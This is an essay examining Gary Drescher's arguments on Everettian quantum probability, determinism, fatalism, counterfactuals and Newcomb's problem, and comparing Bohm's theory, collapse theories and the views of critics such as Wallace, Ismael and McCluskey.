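Counting branches gives the wrong probabilities. Suppose outcome X has a squared amplitude of 0.9 and outcome Y 0.1, and an experimenter repeats the experiment a hundred times. If every run makes two branches, there are 2¹⁰⁰ in the end, one for each possible sequence of results. X occurs between 40 and 60 times in about 96 percent of them, but in a real laboratory it would occur about 90 times. The sequences with 60 or fewer Xs have a combined squared amplitude of less than a trillionth.

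Everett used that tiny total to argue that almost all observers, measured by squared amplitude, see the usual frequencies. This looks circular, because it uses squared amplitude to decide what counts as "almost all". The philosopher Simon Saunders replies that any theory of chance allows for unlucky people whose data mislead them. That is true, but on Everett's view a wildly misleading run certainly happens to somebody, whereas it probably never happens if there is only one world.

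Later Everettians have tried to derive the squared-amplitude rule for probabilities from symmetry. Suppose X has amplitude √(2/3) and Y has √(1/3), and an irrelevant quantum event splits the X branch into two equal parts. Each part has amplitude √(2/3) × 1/√2 = √(1/3), the same as Y. There are now three branches with equal amplitudes, and if equal amplitudes mean equal probabilities, each has a probability of 1/3. X occurs in two of them, so its probability is 2/3, the square of its original amplitude.

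This works only if splitting the X branch leaves the chance of X unchanged. Someone who counts branches would say the chance rose from 1/2 to 2/3. David Deutsch and Wallace recast the problem as one about rational betting, and Wallace argues that a rational person doesn't care about branching that makes no difference to her rewards. He has a good argument against counting, since decoherence leaves no definite number of branches to count. But other critics have proposed further rules for betting, and some doubt that facts about rational choice could explain laboratory frequencies at all. Richard Dawid and Karim Thébault also find the appeal to decoherence circular. Everettians ignore the interference between branches because its amplitude is small, but a small amplitude is a reason to ignore something only if amplitude is already connected to probability.

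Lev Vaidman tries to explain what the probabilities refer to. In his example, Alice falls asleep before an automatic experiment and wakes in one of two identical rooms, depending on the result. She knows that both results occurred but not which room she is in. Critics reply that her uncertainty comes too late, because she needs probabilities before the experiment to decide what to expect. The physicist Michael Ridley argued in 2025 that recent accounts still solve neither problem. He proposes basing the uncertainty on worlds extended in time, which fits well with Drescher's static spacetime. If whole histories exist, and two of them are exactly alike until the experiment, Alice can wonder beforehand which one she is in.

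The philosopher David Papineau thinks critics hold Everett to an unfair standard, since the textbook theory just asserts that probabilities are squared amplitudes. Blackshaw and Franklin accept his point but think Everettians still need to explain why this is so. They also observe that every proposed solution adds something to the equations, if only a principle of rationality. So it isn't quite enough for Drescher to keep the equations and drop collapse. The problem doesn't make the universe less deterministic, but it affects the evidence for Everett's version. Experiments support quantum mechanics because the frequencies physicists observe match the squared amplitudes. If Everettians cannot explain why they should match, those experiments do not support Everett's version.

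### The rivals

Drescher could have kept determinism without accepting many worlds. In the theory that David Bohm published in 1952, every particle always has a definite position, and a wave that never collapses guides its motion. When a particle goes through an interferometer, it takes one path while the wave takes both. Only one detector fires, and the particle's exact starting position determines which. Observers have no special role, and probability reflects ordinary ignorance about where the particles started.

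However, the wave guides each particle in a way that depends on where distant particles are at the same instant. That requires a fact about which distant events are simultaneous, and special relativity provides none. By accepting Bohm's theory, Drescher would give up the best scientific argument for his static spacetime. His view of the mind creates another difficulty, because Bohm's wave contains all of Everett's branches, including patterns that behave like people who saw the other result. If such patterns are conscious, Bohm's theory also has many worlds, plus a set of particles that marks one of them.

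Other physicists treat collapse as a random physical process that happens without any observer. To accept this, Drescher would have to give up only determinism. Neither Bohm's theory nor these collapse theories yet extend fully to relativistic quantum field theory, the basis of modern particle physics, whereas Everett's extends to it without alteration. Blackshaw and Franklin count this as real progress, though they warn that if Everett adds nothing to the physics, he may only be relabelling it. In surveys of physicists, Everett's is by far the most popular realist interpretation. Collapse theories have the advantage of making slightly different predictions from the Schrödinger equation, so an experiment could one day show that they are right and that the universe is not as Drescher describes it.

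## How the physics bears on determinism, counterfactuals and choice

If tomorrow already exists, a student might wonder why she should study for tomorrow's exam. In static spacetime, there is already a fact about whether she passes or fails. Fatalism, the conclusion that her efforts are pointless, is much older than relativity. Earlier versions started from the idea that statements about the future are already true, or that God already knows what everyone will do. Hunt (2006), in *Against Chronogeometrical Fatalism*, points out that the argument from spacetime resembles these, and reports that many people who have thought hard about relativity's spacetime believe it leaves nobody free or morally responsible.

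Drescher gives his answer in the title of his fifth chapter, "Inalterability Does Not Imply Futility." The student's pass may be a permanent feature of spacetime, but so is her studying, and she passes because she studies.

### Choice as a mechanical process

In a passage that Clark quotes from page 192, Drescher defines choice as a process in which an agent examines what would be the case if it took one action or another, then selects an action according to its preferences. A machine that does this is a choice machine. Some people object that such a machine makes no real choice because the outcome was predetermined. Drescher replies that one could just as well say a motor exerts no force because its motion was predetermined, when in both cases the process really takes place.

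In the 2009 talk, Drescher imagined an agent in a deterministic virtual world, with fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. The agent works out what would follow from each move, prefers the fruit and goes right. A fatalist agent that saw no point in doing anything would get less fruit. He argued that engineers who wanted successful agents would therefore build choice machines, like the first agent, and that natural selection would also favour such machines.

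Clark mentions that Drescher also uses the example of safely crossing a street. Suppose a woman waits at the kerb while a lorry passes, and it is already a fact that she will be alive at noon. The fatalist concludes that she needn't have waited. But her survival depends on her waiting, since she would have died if she had stepped out. The fatalist wrongly treats every fixed outcome as independent of her actions, as tomorrow's sunrise is.

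A reader of the talk objected to Drescher's calling actions "inalterable". Given deterministic laws and a particular earlier state of the world, the agent must go right. But the earlier state could have been different, so going right isn't necessary in itself. The reader thought the main argument survived this objection, and it does, because Drescher needs only the weaker claim that no event in spacetime ever changes.

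Other critics think Drescher's definition of choice requires too little. In their view, a person chooses freely only if she could have acted differently even if everything up to that moment, including her reasons and preferences, had been the same. The virtual agent cannot do that. But if a person could, her reasons and preferences would not explain why she acted one way and not the other, so it is hard to see how this freedom would give her more control. Drescher's definition keeps the part of choice that helps people get what they want. Whether that is also enough for blame and punishment is a separate question.

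### The action that never happens

The virtual agent never steps to the left, so its spacetime contains no fall from the cliff for it to learn about. It has to use what it knows about cliffs to calculate what would happen if it did step left. Drescher points out that this very calculation ensures the agent never takes the step. He calls the link between an action and what would follow from it the "would-be-if" relation. Philosophers call statements about such links counterfactuals.

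Determinism complicates counterfactuals. A woman who kept her hand down at noon would have raised it only if the past had been different or the laws had failed. The philosopher David Lewis usually kept the past the same until shortly before the action and then allowed a small "miracle", a violation of the laws. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, sets the action directly and recalculates only its effects. *Decision theory*, an essay on LessWrong, describes an agent that chooses in Pearl's way. The agent treats each thing it "could" do as a possible value for its action in the diagram, and calculates what "would" follow without changing the action's causes.

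In the talk Drescher said that neither method was necessarily right for making choices. His own examples keep the laws and let the past differ, which philosophers call backtracking. The choice of method rarely matters in practice, because the agent will conclude by any of them that there is fruit on the right and a cliff on the left. But the methods can lead to different choices when something in the past is sensitive to what the agent will do.

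### Acting for the sake of the past

Drescher's simplest example in the talk concerns the state of the universe a billion years ago. He defined a property P, which a state has if the laws of physics lead from it to his right hand being raised exactly a billion years later. If, on a whim, he wants the universe to have had P, he only has to raise his hand, and if he prefers it not to have had P, he keeps his hand down.

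Drescher does not change the past by raising his hand, and he denied that he causes anything in it. He claimed only that he has as much choice about P as about raising his hand, since neither can change from what it is and each goes with the other. He called this link a subjunctive means-end relation, in which an action can serve a goal without causing it.

P describes the past in terms of a present event. Under determinism, it is also a fact about where the particles were a billion years ago, although no one could read it from them. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has shown that money can depend on such a fact. A woman must take one of two bets on whether the past was such as to make her take Bet 2. If it was, Bet 1 wins $10 and Bet 2 wins $1. If it wasn't, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 loses $10. Bet 1 therefore pays $9 more whatever the past was like. But under determinism, everyone who takes Bet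 1 loses $1 and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. Someone who holds the past fixed while comparing the bets will therefore choose Bet 1, knowing that it will lose.

In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, a benefactor shows a woman a transparent box containing $1,000 and a sealed, opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both. A few minutes earlier, the benefactor recorded the state of her surroundings in great detail and ran a fast simulation to predict her choice. He put the million in the opaque box only if the simulation showed her taking that box alone.

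| | Benefactor predicted the opaque box alone | Benefactor predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking both boxes is that the money is already there or it isn't, and she gets $1,000 more either way. The case for taking one is that people who do so usually leave much richer. If the predictions are right 90 percent of the time, people who take one box average $900,000, while people who take both average $101,000. With these payoffs, people who take one box do better on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

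Defenders of taking both boxes say that the benefactor has simply arranged to reward irrational people, like an examiner who gives marks only for wrong answers. Drescher replies that the woman, unlike a student in such an exam, knows about the arrangement and can take it into account. His opponents can answer that she should have done so before the benefactor recorded her surroundings, perhaps by training herself to take one box, and that it is now too late. Drescher doesn't accept that it is too late, because the state of the universe a billion years ago is also in the past, and he can still pick his action according to whether he wants that state to have had P.

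Drescher extends the argument to a version in which both boxes are transparent. In the simulation, the woman sees $1 million in the large box, and the benefactor puts the million there only if she would then take that box alone. Drescher holds that she should leave the $1,000 even when she can see the million. If she took both, he says, the million would not be there, although in fact it is. He admitted that he could not fully defend this counterintuitive conclusion in a short talk. His best argument is that people who disagree with him never see the million.

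### Causation, correlation or something else

McCluskey agrees that the woman should take one box but rejects Drescher's reason, which relies on a subjunctive relation that is supposed to fall between causation and correlation. McCluskey thinks the relation is causation, so that taking one box causes the benefactor to put the money in it. Otherwise, he cannot see why it should count as more than a correlation. He suggests that a person may make a choice some time before she notices that it has become irrevocable.

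If her choice really happens before the benefactor makes his prediction, it can cause the prediction in the ordinary way. This would remove much of the mystery from Newcomb's problem, but it greatly stretches the idea of choice. The benefactor might record her brain before she has heard of the boxes. In the hand-raising example, she would have had to choose a billion years before she was born.

Drescher has a good reason to deny that the link between the woman's choice and the opaque box's contents is causal. Suppose a stranger who wasn't in the simulation grabs her arm and makes her take the opaque box alone. If the benefactor had predicted that she would take both, the box is still empty. An action's causal effects don't depend on whether she decided to take it, so if the stranger pushed her hand against a light switch, the light would still come on.

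It is harder to show that the link is more than a correlation. Suppose a careful woman has crossed the same road thousands of times, always looking first and crossing only when it was clear. If she now sees a lorry coming, she should not conclude that the road would be clear if she stepped out. Yet that reasoning resembles Drescher's advice about the transparent boxes. In both cases, someone sees something and concludes that it would not be there if they acted differently. Backtracking alone doesn't distinguish the cases, because a past in which she steps out might be one with a clear road or one in which she was careless.

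Drescher's best reply is that the benefactor's simulation reproduces the woman's reasoning, while the lorry driver's movements are unrelated to that reasoning. Her brain and the simulation work out the same answer to the same question, much as two calculators both show 7 when someone enters 3 + 4. Neither calculator causes the other's result, but the results match because both calculators do the same sum.

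The philosopher John Leslie (1991) described a similar link across space. He imagined an exact double of himself in the other half of the universe. If he throws a stone, his double does too, so he can make sure that a bird dies over there by throwing a stone here. He called this "quasi-causing" and thought it "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done".

This reply gives Drescher a relation that is neither causation nor ordinary correlation. It also separates his view from evidential decision theory, which recommends whatever action would be the best news about how things are. Once the woman sees the million, taking both boxes is no longer bad news about whether it is there, so under evidential decision theory she should take both. Drescher described his book's theory as "a modified evidentialist theory", and the modification changes what she should do in this case.

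But Drescher still needs a rule for when two processes count as the same reasoning, and for what would follow if that reasoning had come out differently. He conceded that a fully convincing case would require a theory of the would-be-if relation, which he did not provide in the talk. McCluskey's objection is partly right, because Drescher identified cases that the relation should cover but did not define it exactly. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) name him as a forerunner of their theory, which relies on a relation they call subjunctive dependence.

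### What time-symmetric laws contribute

Drescher's hand-raising example of choice about the past requires only that the past determine the future. It doesn't require time-symmetric laws, under which the present determines the past as fully as it determines the future. A program that replaces two numbers with their sum can't run backwards, but if it now stores 7, the original pair must have added up to 7. In the same way, if Drescher raises his hand, the universe must have had P, even if many different pasts would have led to the same present.

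Time symmetry is more useful against the idea that the past forces people to act. The best-known form of this idea is the "consequence argument", which the philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave in 1983. It holds that the past and the laws of nature together entail everything people do, and since nobody controls the past or the laws, nobody controls what they do. Jenann Ismael answers this argument in her book *How Physics Makes Us Free*. According to Carl Hoefer's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she points out that under time-symmetric laws the future also entails everything people do now. Hardly anyone feels compelled by next year's events, and people have no better reason to feel compelled by last year's.

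Ismael denies that the past is wholly outside people's control. She holds that if Mary had acted differently, the past would have differed in some microscopic details. Drescher relies on the same kind of backtracking. Ismael also holds that the laws are partly summaries of everything that ever happens, including human actions, so people help to make the laws what they are. Hoefer doubts that she needs this second claim, because denying that the past is beyond control already defeats the argument. Drescher's examples don't depend on it either, since they keep the laws as they are.

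Ismael and Drescher differ more in how they use these links to the past. Ismael uses them to answer a threat to freedom. Drescher treats them as reasons for acting, which is a bolder claim, and one could accept Ismael's answer to the consequence argument and still take both boxes. Hoefer explains that the links seldom matter in ordinary life because people's choices usually have visible consequences in the future but constrain the past only in microscopic ways that nobody notices or cares about. They matter in Newcomb's problem because the benefactor examines those microscopic details to decide whether to put a million dollars in a box or leave it empty.

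This leaves the question of why causes come before their effects. In the talk, Drescher described causal relations as specifying how the universe computes later states from earlier ones. That description can't fully explain the order, because under time-symmetric laws one can also compute earlier states from later ones.

His billiard balls suggest a better one, although the talk doesn't draw this connection. Suppose the programmer changes one small ball's velocity at t = +42 and recalculates in both directions. The futureward calculation gives another ordinary history, but in the pastward one the finely matched collisions begin to fail and the special state at t = 0 no longer appears. To keep that state, the programmer has to find a slightly different set of independent starting velocities that leads to the changed ball. Some of the enormous number of possible sets will give a history that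 looks almost the same up to t = +42 and may look very different afterwards. If counterfactuals must respect the special state, then the same thing that limits memories to what came before an event also puts the event's visible effects after it.

Drescher's account fits static spacetime well. *The Asymmetry of Influence* argues that a static theory of time needs to explain why people find the past and future so different when both are equally real. A theory in which only the past and present exist builds in the difference. In Drescher's model, the difference and the direction of causation would both come from the special state. But this explanation depends on the rule that counterfactuals must respect that state, and the rule doesn't follow from the laws of collision.

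### Whether choice needs determinism

Choice machines don't need a deterministic universe. A chess program on unreliable hardware still compares moves and selects one, as long as errors are rare. Randomness doesn't help it choose, either. Hoefer notes Ismael's doubt that microscopic randomness could become free will at the scale of human action.

Newcomb's problem requires predictability, which is different from determinism. A deterministic system can be too complicated to predict, and people can often predict a friend's choices without knowing whether the universe is deterministic. Drescher admitted that his benefactor's near-perfect accuracy was physically implausible, but the argument from average winnings works with a much less accurate predictor. The prediction also has to remain hidden. Ismael discusses devices wired to do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts, and a person who heard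 the benefactor's prediction could do the same. The opaque box prevents this, and it also means the simulation doesn't have to predict its own result.

To extend the argument to ethics, Drescher drops the assumptions of determinism and a predictor. He considers two people who reason alike about whether to cooperate. Each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion, just as someone good at arithmetic can predict another person's answer to a sum.

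The hand-raising example is the exception, because it needs strict determinism, and Everett's kind of determinism poses a problem for it. Drescher's definition of P assumes that the laws lead to one result. In Everett's theory, the complete quantum state of a billion years ago leads to branches in which Drescher raises his hand, others in which he doesn't, and a great many in which human beings never evolved. He could redefine P to refer to a single branch's history, but then the state of the universe alone would no longer determine whether P holds. In Bohm's theory, where particles always have definite positions, the example works as it stands.

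Newcomb's problem mostly avoids this difficulty because the benefactor looks back only a few minutes. If the woman has firm reasons for her choice, she will probably make the same one in nearly all the branches that form in that time, as measured by squared amplitude.

### Choosing when every outcome occurs

Everett's interpretation also gives fatalism a new form. If every quantum outcome occurs in some branch, a woman might think it makes no difference whether she looks before crossing the road, since some version of her will be hit either way.

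Drescher's answer to the ordinary fatalist also applies here. Accidents may be certain to occur in some branches, but the total squared amplitude of those branches depends on what she does. Suppose it would be one part in a hundred if she didn't look and one part in a million if she did. A choice machine that prefers to avoid accidents then has a good reason to look. She also doesn't automatically make every possible choice. Branches form when the surroundings record a quantum difference, and weighing reasons is not in itself such an event. If she has almost no preference between two actions, a tiny disturbance in her brain may lead different versions of her to act differently, but each version will still have gone through a process of choice.

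This answer assumes that she should care about branches in proportion to their squared amplitudes. Everettians still disagree about why she should, and Deutsch and Wallace's answer itself relies on principles of rational choice. Drescher therefore cannot treat the quantum probabilities as settled and then base his account of choice on them. In an Everettian universe, a choice machine needs those probabilities, or a substitute for them, before it can prefer one action to another. Bohm's theory and the random collapse theories avoid this problem because only one outcome occurs in them.
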